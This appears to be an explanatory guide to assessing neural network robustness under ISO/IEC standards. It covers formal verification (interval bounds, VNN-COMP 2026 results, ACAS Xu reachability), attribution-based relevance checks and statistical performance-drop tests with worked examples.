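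Interval propagation is the simplest form of abstract interpretation, in which one replaces the exact set of possible values with a simpler shape that contains it. Because the shape leaves nothing out, a proof obtained this way is correct. Logicians call a method sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it settles every question eventually. Interval propagation is sound and incomplete, while the case analysis above is both. The result is inconclusive at $e = 0.5$, where the class is stable, and equally inconclusive at $e = 0.7$, where it is not. A buyer should therefore not treat "no proof" as a failed test. (Random sampling has the opposite strength: it might hit on the counterexample at 0.7, but could never prove stability at 0.5.)

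Better shapes keep track of how the values depend on each other. At $e = 0.5$, the difference $x_1 - x_2$ runs from −0.6 to 1.4, and over that range its ReLU never rises above the straight line through the two end points:

$$h_2 \le 0.7\,(x_1 - x_2) + 0.42.$$

The margin is then at least $0.3x_1 + 1.7x_2 - 0.42$, whose smallest value is −0.1. This is still inconclusive, but it is much closer to the true minimum than −0.8 because most of the $x_1$ term cancels. For $e$ from 0.2 to 0.8, the bound is $1.4 - 3e$.

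| $e$ | True smallest margin | Straight-line bound | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −1.6 |

The evaluator can close the remaining gap by treating $x_1 \ge x_2$ and $x_1 < x_2$ separately. The bounds at $e = 0.5$ then become 0.2 and 0.6, which completes the proof. The evaluator can also cut the range of $x_1$ into equal pieces and use plain intervals on each. This takes six pieces at $e = 0.5$ but 60 at $e = 0.59$, because the proof requires more work as the region gets closer to a real counterexample.

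### How far the tools scale

Researchers have compared programs for such proofs every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools. Each task, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The best tools combine straight-line bounds with splitting, much as described above, and run on graphics processors.

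The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances (93.8%) in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Claude Code, a coding assistant, wrote Vibecheck for two researchers over two months.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft turn advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
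| Remaining life of aircraft parts (Collins) | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Generated images of a car ahead (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The network for the aircraft parts predicts a number, so a sensitivity criterion suits it. Some of the properties allow 2 to 16 sensor values to vary by 5% to 40% and limit how the prediction may change. Seven tools solved every instance, showing that 45 of the properties hold and 17 do not.

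The difficulty of a proof depends on how many inputs can vary as well as on the size of the network. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters, but only five input numbers vary, so the region is easier to divide. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but in some of its 18 instances only one pixel can change.

The share of 93.8% describes these benchmarks, and a firm can't assume the same success rate for its own questions. Almost a third of all instances involve tiny sentence classifiers, and without them the share is 90.9%. Other choices lower the share. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, leaves out photographs that a quick method could already verify. But every benchmark was created because someone thought the tools had a chance of solving it.

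A test by Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, gives a better idea of what a buyer would get. He ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers that their developers had trained to make proofs easier, using 10,000 test photographs for each and allowing up to 1,000 seconds per photograph. One network, trained for changes of up to 2 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, labelled 83.5% of the photographs correctly. For 66.0% of all the photographs, the label was correct and the tool could also prove it stable. With a network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. The second network's proofs cover larger changes, but it mislabels more than two in five unaltered photographs. Across all six networks, the tool ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 photographs, and for one wide network it did so on about one in seven.

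### When the verifier is wrong

A bug in a verification program can make its proofs wrong. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 955 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for the tool Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The counts combine the two kinds of error, so they do not show how many were false proofs. False proofs are more dangerous because someone may rely on them.

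A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 sentence instances, but 86 penalties reduced its total to −3,270 points, which gave it a score of zero on that benchmark. A firm buying a verifier for safety work has reason to weigh errors at least as heavily.

The organisers usually do not know the right answer. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. But if every tool wrongly claims a proof, nobody notices the error. Two benchmarks address this problem. In one, the proposer built 100 networks from logical formulas, half with a solution and half without, so the right answers are known. In the other, the proposers hid counterexamples that ordinary search methods have trouble finding. A longer-term aim is to make each tool output a proof that a separate program can check.

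Rounding is another problem. At $e = 0.6$ the smallest margin of the two-input network is exactly zero, so a rounding error in the last digit can decide between A and B. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the same counterexample sometimes produced different outputs on different hardware, which the organisers had not seen in earlier years. In 2026 they ran all counterexamples with fixed software versions. A tool kept its points if its counterexample missed the required violation by no more than 0.0001, but that counterexample did not count against a tool that claimed a proof. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round when they run the network, so a proof about the formula may not hold for the program when inputs are close to the border.

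### Transformers

In Part 2, ISO/IEC states that formal methods can be applied to all types of neural networks, but that transformers, the networks behind most current language models, pose many challenges. The hardest part is self-attention, the step in which the network weights each part of the input by its relation to the other parts. ISO/IEC gives two reasons, cross-nonlinearity and cross-position dependency. Cross-position dependency means that a change to one word affects the values computed for all the others, so the evaluator cannot bound them separately.

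Cross-nonlinearity arises because self-attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose two words have weights $w$ and $1 - w$, and a later step multiplies these weights. For $w$ between 0 and 1, the product is at most 0.25, but interval propagation gives an upper bound of 1. Splitting the range in half lowers the bound to 0.5, and splitting it into four lowers it to 0.375. One split made the bound exact for a ReLU, which consists of two straight pieces, but the product is curved, so each further split only brings the bound closer to 0.25.

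ISO/IEC describes one published method, which breaks each layer into linear steps, functions of a single variable and the operations of self-attention, and handles each kind in turn. Several tools in the competition can handle transformers, but the transformer benchmark contains two image models with two and three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, while large language models have billions. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, deliberately made its models shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component with an easier one. The models label about 60% of small photographs correctly, and the properties allow each brightness value to move by one step in 255.

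Part 2 also states that most current neural networks are piecewise linear, meaning they are made of straight pieces, like the two-input network. Transformers are not, so the better-established techniques in Part 2 may not carry over to a chatbot.

With text, it is also unclear what counts as a small change, since there is no word half a step away from "car". Ladner and colleagues explain that the proposers of the sentence benchmark took a sentence, produced variants with the same meaning, and used a language model to convert each into a list of numbers. Treating each list as a point, they drew the smallest box around the points and asked whether a small classifier gives the same label everywhere in it. It does for 418 of the boxes but not for the other 662. However, a counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. A proof also has limits, because a new paraphrase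 can fall outside the box and because the proof covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers.

### Does a proof about pixels cover weather and lighting?

ISO/IEC suggests verifying robustness to environmental conditions through "relevant proxy specifications". A common candidate is the region in which each pixel's value may change by up to $e$, but this may not be a relevant proxy for weather.

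If an evaluator has proved that a label is stable when each pixel changes by up to 8 steps out of 255, the proof covers dimming the whole photograph by 3%, because even a white pixel then loses fewer than 8 steps. Dimming by 10% takes more than 25 steps from a white pixel, so the proof does not cover that change in a photograph that contains one. It also does not cover a raindrop that darkens one pixel by 100 steps, even if no person would notice the difference.

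The two-input network shows that the distance $e$ can be a poor measure of changes in lighting. If fading light multiplies both readings by $k$, the input becomes $(k, 0.6k)$ and the margin becomes $1.2k$. The margin is positive for every positive $k$, so dimming never changes the class. But at $k = 0.3$ the first reading has moved by 0.7, and for $e = 0.7$ there is a counterexample. An evaluator who looked only at $e$ would conclude that the network might fail in poor light, but it actually fails when the second reading alone drops by 0.7, perhaps because something covers that sensor. Most of the changes that weather causes fall outside the region, which also includes many that no weather would produce.

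It is better to describe the condition by a few numbers and vary those, as with the factor $k$ above. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a generative network slants a picture of a handwritten digit, and a classifier identifies the digit in the result. The evaluator treats the two networks as one and varies the inputs that control the slant. Six tools solved all 72 instances, proving 64 and refuting 8. The proofs apply to real slanted handwriting only as far as the generative network imitates it well. To use this approach for fog, someone would have to build a network that generates fog and show that the fog is realistic.

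For camera movement, geometry can replace the generative network. The MetaRoom benchmark uses detailed three-dimensional scans of rooms to compute how each pixel changes when the camera moves. The best tools proved 93 of 100 properties and refuted 6. But the movements are only about a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree, far less than the vibration of any robot. The benchmark also simplifies the problem by giving each pixel its own range. A proof therefore still holds for the real movement, but a counterexample may be a picture that the camera could not take from any position.

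A supplier with a proof for a pixel region can therefore claim stability under slight dimming of the photographs tested. To claim stability in rain, fog or dusk, the supplier would need a model of the condition, a proof over a realistic range of it, and photographs taken in that condition to check the model against.

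## Relevance and reachability: a vehicle classifier and an aircraft collision avoidance system

Stability and sensitivity concern only what a network returns for a given input. Part 2 has two more criteria, relevance and reachability, which an evaluator can't apply without outside information. Someone has to decide which inputs ought to matter for relevance, and model what happens in the world after the network produces its output for reachability.

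### Recognising a vehicle by its wheels

Relevance is the order of importance of the inputs for a given output. Part 2 gives the example of a vehicle classifier. An evaluator can check whether the most relevant pixels lie on a particular part of the object, such as the wheels. Suppose the developer requires at least half of the 100 most relevant pixels to lie on the wheels. The evaluator scores every pixel of a photograph for its influence on the label "car" and finds 60 of the top 100 on the wheels, so the network passes for this photograph. Another network also returns "car", but it fails because 80 of its top 100 pixels lie on the road. It may well mislabel a car parked on grass.

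ISO/IEC recommends relevance checks for tasks that people can also do, because a person can judge the reasons for the network's output. If those reasons are right, robustness can be "justified and not just asserted".

The evaluator should state the domain and the expected result or, if that result cannot be specified in advance, at least the method for judging it. The standard requires the corresponding details for stability and sensitivity ("shall") but only recommends them here ("should"). A supplier would therefore not breach the standard by reporting that a classifier relies on the wheels without stating for which photographs.

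Experts may also disagree. One may insist on the wheels, while another accepts a network that relies on the windscreen and headlights. ISO/IEC concedes that two networks can both be acceptable even if their relevance results differ widely. It recommends that the protocol for comparing networks include a way to settle such conflicts, for example a vote, but it does not specify a voting rule. The rule matters because relevance is an ordering. Suppose three experts rank the parts that ought to matter most:

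- wheels, windscreen, headlights
- windscreen, headlights, wheels
- headlights, wheels, windscreen

Two of the three experts rank the wheels above the windscreen, two rank the windscreen above the headlights, and two rank the headlights above the wheels, so majority voting yields no overall order. The evaluator can avoid this by asking each expert only whether the network's own ordering is acceptable, but the result still depends on who is on the panel.

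### Attribution methods that disagree

The experts also need to know how the evaluator computed the scores. An attribution method is a program that scores each input for its influence on one prediction, and different methods can give different scores for the same network. In the two-input network, the margin near the input (1, 0.6) is $2x_2$, so a slight change in $x_1$ has no effect. A method based on the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input moves, gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 2. Another method replaces an input with zero and records how much the margin falls. The margin falls from 1.2 to 0.6 without $x_1$ and to 0 without $x_2$, so this method finds $x_1$ responsible for half the margin. Both results are correct, because the first method measures the effect of changing an input slightly and the second measures the effect of removing it.

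Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often this happens in practice. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One described a refused loan where one method treated a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another treated it as a reason against. Most looked at the top inputs, their order and their signs, and paid little attention to the scores, which different methods calculate on different scales.

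The researchers based their measures on these habits. Feature agreement is the fraction of the top $k$ inputs that two methods have in common, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position. If one method ranks wheels, windscreen and road highest, and another ranks wheels, road and headlights, their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 1/3. Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on eight models and four datasets, and found that the methods often disagreed across types of model and data.

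They also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The samples are small and consist of people who already use these tools. But an evaluator who checks for the wheels faces the same choice, and ISO/IEC allows several methods. Unless the protocol specifies one beforehand, a supplier can try several and report whichever ranks the wheels highest.

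Later work tries to reduce the disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets a developer control the amount of disagreement while training the network. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) measures the disagreement in programs that summarise text and explores explaining the text in segments. Agreement would make the evaluator's job easier, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. For most real networks, nobody has a list of the true influences to check them against.

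### From one photograph to a domain

Attributions can also change when the input barely changes. Krishna and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that explanations from popular methods were unstable and could be deliberately manipulated. In the two-input network, moving from (0.81, 0.8) to (0.79, 0.8) lowers the margin only from 1.60 to 1.59, and the class remains A. But the gradient scores change from 0 and 2 to 1 and 1, because the second ReLU switches off.

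In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC warns that a relevance analysis in a statistical assessment is valid for only one input at a time. Generalising to a domain with many dimensions is difficult because the interpretation can vary widely between inputs. A person also has to interpret each result, and generalising amplifies that person's bias. For example, if an engineer looks at 20 photographs of cars from the side and concludes that the network recognises cars by their wheels, the conclusion may be wrong for cars seen from the front, where the wheels are mostly hidden.

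Part 2, by contrast, requires a relevance criterion to hold over a domain, and suggests symbolic or logical calculation as a way to show that it does. Such a calculation is possible for the two-input network. If each reading can move by less than 0.2 from (1, 0.6), $x_1$ stays larger than $x_2$, so at every point the margin is $2x_2$ and $x_2$ has the greater influence.

Another definition of relevance comes with a guarantee. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them determines the class, whatever values the other inputs take within their limits. If the readings can move by up to 0.7, fixing $x_2$ at 0.6 keeps the margin at 0.9 or above, so $x_2$ alone is sufficient for class A. Fixing $x_1$ at 1 is not sufficient, because the network can still return B, for example when $x_2$ is −0.1.

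This definition removes the choice between attribution methods. It also gives the wheels example an exact meaning, which is that the label provably stays "car" when the wheel pixels are fixed and all the others vary. If the other pixels can take any value, the region includes pictures of an airplane with those wheels, and no good classifier should label them "car". If they can change by only a few brightness steps, the proof is feasible but establishes much less. An evaluator may also need a separate proof attempt for each pixel to find the smallest sufficient set. Someone still has to decide whether the classifier should rely on the wheels.

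### Does relevance measure robustness?

SC 42 defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance, but a relevance result does not measure performance. Two classifiers could both score 93% on clear photographs and 91% on blurred ones, making them equally robust to blur, even if one relies on wheels and the other on the road surface. Only the classifier that relies on wheels would pass the relevance check.

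The result is still useful because it suggests what to test next. An engineer who sees that a network relies on the road can photograph cars on grass, on a ferry and in snow, and measure how far the accuracy falls. This second test measures robustness, and it may show that the worry was unfounded. ISO/IEC's claim that the right reasons justify robustness is harder to accept, because a network that recognises cars by their wheels has a sensible reason but will still fail when deep snow covers the wheels.

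The draft of Part 3 appears to treat relevance in much the same way. It defines the property, but it recommends particular measures for stability, sensitivity and reachability and not for relevance.

### Reachability and its environment model

A network that steers something affects its own next input. If it turns an aircraft left, the other aircraft appears at a different angle a second later. To examine this loop, ISO/IEC requires an environment model, which describes how the agent's action changes its state. With $s_t$ for the state at time $t$, $f$ for the network and $g$ for the environment, the model is

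$$s_{t+1} = g(s_t, f(s_t)).$$

The evaluator also specifies a set of initial states and either failure states to avoid or goal states to reach. For collision avoidance, the criterion is that no sequence starting in an initial state reaches a failure state. Alternatively, the evaluator can use formal methods to find the initial states for which this holds.

ISO/IEC's example is again aircraft collision avoidance. Researchers have studied one such system, ACAS Xu, in detail. It advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. Once a second it returns one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a left or right turn that is either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second). The original design looks up the advisory in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is too large for some certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained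 45 small networks to imitate the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance between the aircraft, two angles and the speeds of the two aircraft. The system chooses a network based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude.

### What the input-output proofs cover

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of an early prototype with a solver of the same name.

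| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved |
| Intruder straight ahead, slower and flying away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved |
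| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted |
| Three others | 1 each | All proved |

The 41 proofs in the top row took about 110 hours. Solvers have improved a great deal since.

A refuted property does not always mean a faulty network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues report that the behaviour behind the 35 refutations turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. But the counterexample after "weak left" was a real discrepancy with the table, and they planned to retrain that network.

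A proved property can also be less useful than it seems. In the third row, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they meet within a second. In that time, even a strong turn moves the aircraft less than 30 feet sideways. If they are at the same altitude, a near collision (coming within 500 feet) is certain. The proof guarantees that the networks advise a turn, but this advice comes far too late. Whether they would have advised a turn early enough is a question about reachability.

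### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, put the same networks into an environment model with generous assumptions. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory at once and exactly. In the initial states, the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart. In the failure states, they are within 500 feet horizontally and have lost vertical separation. The search runs backwards:

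1. Divide the failure states into 1,267,200 regions by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and whether the difference in altitude is changing.
2. For each region, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those positions, rounded to a grid, and keep the ones where a network returns the advisory that leads to the region.
4. Repeat until no positions remain, which proves that the region is unreachable, or until the search arrives at an initial state.

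Rounding leaves the networks only finitely many inputs to process, so the method needs no solver and works for any type of network. A proof applies to a system that rounds its inputs. When the search finds a collision, Bak and Tran replay it on the original networks without rounding.

They usually found a collision in under a minute. In one case the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way, although the system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range. In another the aircraft is already leaving the intruder's path when the system turns it back, so the system itself causes the near collision. In a third the system switches its advice from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder's angle passes from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values describe the same direction, but they are very different numbers as inputs to the network. Bak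 and Tran suspect this jump is the cause.

When Bak and Tran limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes. Airliners cruise more slowly than that, so the result covers few unmanned aircraft. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second, so two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second can cross the danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran mention that existing techniques could cover the time in between.

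They also tried a single pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder, and proved the rounded system safe in about a minute. For the full range of speeds, the verdict on the same networks is "unsafe". A buyer who reads that a collision avoidance network meets a reachability criterion should therefore first check which initial states the result covers.

### Allowing for imperfect pilots

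Those speeds come from Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. Some of the real ACAS X systems were not public, so they built two simpler ones, VerticalCAS for climbing and descending and HorizontalCAS for turning. They divide the possible states into cells and use a verification tool to list every advisory the network could give in each cell. Working forwards, they then mark every cell the aircraft could occupy a second later. As with interval propagation, the marked area includes more than the aircraft can reach, so a failed proof is inconclusive.

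VerticalCAS keeps the aircraft at least 390 feet apart vertically when they lose horizontal separation, provided the intruder flies level and the pilot accelerates exactly as assumed. The limit for a near collision is 100 feet. Julian and Kochenderfer then allowed the pilot's acceleration to deviate. At 5 feet per second squared the guaranteed separation was 101 feet, and at 6 the proof failed. This is closer to robustness in SC 42's sense than a result for one exact environment, because it shows how much the circumstances can change before the guarantee fails.

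When the analysis allowed for pilots responding up to three seconds late, it could no longer rule out near collisions. The network would repeatedly advise a descent and then reverse its advice because the aircraft was still climbing on an older advisory. With a rule against a second reversal, the analysis could rule out near collisions again.

HorizontalCAS tolerated less error. It kept the aircraft 1,046 feet apart under exact turn rates, but the proof failed when those rates could vary slightly. New networks that issued advisories more readily could tolerate deviations of 0.2 degrees per second, but they also produced more alerts. Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove safety with position errors of up to 5% or when the aircraft flew at equal speeds.

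### Random environments

If the environment is random, almost any failure state may be reachable through some unlikely series of movements, so a yes-or-no answer is of little use. ISO/IEC then has the criterion express a probability of reaching the states. For a state $s$ outside the failure states, this probability is

$$P(s) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, f(s))\,P(s'),$$

where $T$ is the probability of moving to $s'$ next, and $P$ is 1 in a failure state. If an advisory leads with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to states whose own collision probabilities are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, the result is 0.15.

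Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) applied this to VerticalCAS in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*. (This is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz who worked on Reluplex.) In their model, the intruder climbs, descends or holds its vertical speed at random, and the pilot reacts one second late and accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time. They again use cells, and assume the worst case where a cell allows several advisories or next cells. For every starting state they considered 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, the probability of a near collision is below 0.0605. The calculation took about ten days.

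The 1 in 17 chance is an upper limit for the worst starting state, not an estimate, and much of it can come from the approximation. In a simpler version with a fixed intruder speed, the limit fell from 1.0 with 340,000 cells to 0.0268 with 12 million, with the same network and aircraft. The number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method suits a network with four inputs but cannot handle one that steers by camera images.

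### Statistical tests of reachability

Simulation avoids that obstacle, because a tester can run any network in a loop and count the failures. The draft of Part 3 cites Lee and Böhme (2023) on estimating the probability that a program reaches a given state. But ISO/IEC recommends statistical tests of reachability only when the output space has few enough dimensions and the tester uses enough sequences to cover it. A network in a loop can produce so many sequences of outputs that a sample may miss the ones that end in failure. Because the network is non-linear, the tester also cannot easily estimate how likely the missed sequences are, and a random, non-linear environment makes that estimate harder.

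The draft gives no figure for "small enough" or "sufficient". ACAS Xu has only five advisories, but one of Bak and Tran's collisions takes 159 seconds to develop. Over that time there are $5^{159}$, or about $10^{111}$, conceivable sequences of advisories. Most could never occur, but a small output space does not guarantee a small number of sequences.

Bak and Tran also measured how much simulation misses. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. When both aircraft flew at the same altitude, each batch contained 17 near collisions on average. When the difference in altitude changed during the encounter, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. In all 150 million encounters of the second kind, the fastest aircraft in a near collision flew at 343 feet per second, while the backward search had found a case at 964 feet per second.

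A tester who ran one such batch without a failure could still claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2 in a million encounters end in a near collision, provided the encounters' speeds and angles are drawn at random in the same way. To extend the claim to real air traffic, the tester would need to know how often each kind of encounter occurs there. Even then, the claim would not show that the failure states are unreachable.

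## Performance drop: speech and image recognition under changed conditions

The most direct statistical test of robustness follows the wording of the definition. A tester measures a network's performance on normal data and on altered data, then calculates the difference. If a speech recogniser gets 94% of words right in a quiet room and 90% beside a busy road, its performance has dropped by 4 percentage points. The tester does not need the network's weights or a model of its environment, so the method works for networks of any size.

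In Part 1, ISO/IEC calls such comparisons contrastive measures. The tester can use several altered datasets, one for each change of circumstances, and the system counts as robust to a change if the drop on that dataset is "sufficiently low". The draft of Part 3 is stricter because it requires the tester to determine a threshold before the assessment. The system "shall be considered robust along that property" if the measured drop is below that threshold.

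ISO/IEC leaves the maximum acceptable performance drop to the tester, who has to base it on the task, the domain, the use case and existing good practice. A firm that doesn't set this threshold at the inception stage has to set it during design and development, after a baseline measurement. This is reasonable, because few firms know at the outset how well their network will perform. But a developer who has already seen how much performance drops in rain, for example, can set the threshold just above that drop so that the network passes.

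The metric has to suit the task. For speech, it is usually the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If a recogniser transcribes "turn left heading two seven zero" as "turn left heading two zero", it has missed one of six words, so the error rate is about 17%. Because a higher rate means worse performance, the tester looks for a rise in this metric instead of a drop.

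The rule describes the comparison as one between in-domain and out-of-domain data, but its examples include added noise and adversarial inputs, which the draft classifies as in-domain. The rule is probably meant to cover both kinds of data, because the draft also requires testers to measure the drop for in-domain perturbations, separately where possible and then in meaningful combinations. Background noise might lower a recogniser's performance by 3 points and a poor microphone by another 3, but the two together might lower it by 12. Ten perturbations form 45 pairs, so testing only the meaningful combinations saves work.

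### Three kinds of dataset

The draft describes three kinds of dataset, which for the German speech recogniser could look like this:

| Kind in the draft | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Common dataset | One set of ordinary data, often altered by a program during the test | 1,000 recordings from quiet rooms, to which a program adds traffic noise |
| Instance-level contrastive data | Pairs that differ only in the condition under test | The same speaker reads the same sentence close to the microphone and across the room |
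| Set-level contrastive data | Two separate sets, possibly of different sizes and from different sources | 1,000 recordings from Hamburg and 600 from Vienna |

Testers mostly use paired sets to measure a drop in performance, and paired instances to check directly how the output responds to a change. A common dataset can serve either purpose.

The tester can acquire the data in four ways: by selecting existing recordings, generating new ones, searching a collection for pairs that differ only in the relevant condition, or transforming recordings by hand or with a program. ISO/IEC requires the tester to document and justify the choice of method and any tools used.

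Transforming existing data is easy, but it may leave out part of the real condition. People raise their voices beside a busy road, and a program that mixes traffic noise into a quiet recording does not reproduce that. Separate sets give the tester real recordings, but they may differ in several ways at once. If the speakers in Vienna used telephones and those in Hamburg used studio microphones, the performance drop reflects the equipment as well as the dialect. The draft requires the main difference between the sets to be the one under test, which can be hard to achieve.

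### Two networks and a threshold of 5 points

Suppose a tester has 1,000 normal and 1,000 altered photographs and sets a threshold of 5 points.

| Network | Normal | Altered | Drop | 95% interval for the drop | Result under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 88% | 7 points | 4.6 to 9.4 | Fails |
| B | 80% | 76% | 4 points | 0.4 to 7.6 | Passes |

As in the earlier example of two networks in rain, the less accurate one passes. But neither result is secure, because both drops depend on which photographs happened to be in the sets. With $n$ independent photographs in each set, and accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of the drop is

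$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

The standard error for A is 1.24 points, and the interval in the table extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of A's measured drop of 7 points. The interval includes the 5-point limit, so the test has not established that A fails. B's pass is even less certain. If B's true drop were 6 points, B would still pass a test of this size about 30% of the time.

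Part 1 addresses this problem by requiring "an appropriate statistical test" for the decision on robustness, but as a technical report it cannot oblige anyone to carry one out. The draft of Part 3 can impose requirements but, oddly for a document on statistical methods, its main rule includes no statistical test. The rule only compares two numbers and sets no minimum number of items. A tester who photographed ten cars in sunshine and ten in rain, and found that the network got eight right each time, would have to consider it robust to rain. Other clauses require complete and representative datasets, which ten photographs hardly are, but they don't set a minimum number either.

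The drafters could fix this by allowing three outcomes. The system passes if the whole interval lies below the threshold and fails if the whole interval lies above it. Otherwise, the tester needs more data. If the accuracies stayed the same, about 1,500 photographs in each set would be enough for A to fail. B would need about 13,200 to pass, because its drop is closer to the threshold and its accuracy is nearer to 50%, where chance has more effect.

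Paired instances can narrow the interval without requiring more photographs. Suppose the altered photographs show the same 1,000 scenes as the normal ones, and A loses 80 that it had right but gains 10 that it had wrong. The drop is still 7 points, but the interval shrinks to between 5.2 and 8.8, which establishes A's failure. If B loses 55 and gains 15, its interval runs from 2.4 to 5.6 and its result is still inconclusive. Pairing also removes the risk that one set happens to contain harder scenes.

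Speech tends to have the opposite problem, because recordings by one person resemble each other. With 50 speakers and 20 recordings each, a modest correlation of 0.1 between recordings by the same speaker means the 1,000 recordings provide about as much information as 345 independent ones. If both of A's sets had this structure, with different speakers in each, the interval would widen to run from 2.9 to 11.1 points, so a tester who ignored the correlation would overstate the certainty of the result.

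The result also depends on which photographs the tester counts as normal. If half of them show the altered condition, A scores 91.5% on the normal set, its drop is 3.5 points, and it passes without any change to the network. The draft requires the normal set to represent the intended domain, so one can detect this manipulation only if the developer has described the domain precisely enough to determine what share of the photographs should show the altered condition.

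### Drops on corrupted and new photographs

Researchers had measured drops in accuracy on photographs for years before the draft. Most worked with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet test photographs altered by 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, snow, fog and digital compression, each at five levels of severity.

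They then calculated two scores relative to AlexNet, a network from 2012. The first compares the errors on corrupted photographs. The second compares only the increase in errors, which for a network with error rate $E$ and a corruption $c$ is

$$\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right),$$

where $s$ is the severity. ResNet-50, a later network, mislabelled 23.9% of the clean photographs, against 43.5% for AlexNet. Its errors on corrupted photographs averaged 76.7% of AlexNet's, but its increase in errors averaged 105% of AlexNet's. By subtraction, the better network is therefore slightly less robust. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the apparent progress in robustness was progress in ordinary accuracy. Some other designs did improve on both scores. For ResNeXt-101 they were 62.2% and 80.1%.

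In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. They tried to follow the original procedures as closely as possible, using the same sources and similar instructions for the people who chose the pictures. Although they did not corrupt any images, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by about 10 to 14 on ImageNet.

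Chance could explain only a point or so. Another suspicion was that developers had tuned their networks to the old test photographs over the years. But then the newest networks should have lost the most, and they lost the least on CIFAR-10. There the new accuracy followed a line:

$$\text{new} = 1.69 \times \text{original} - 72.7.$$

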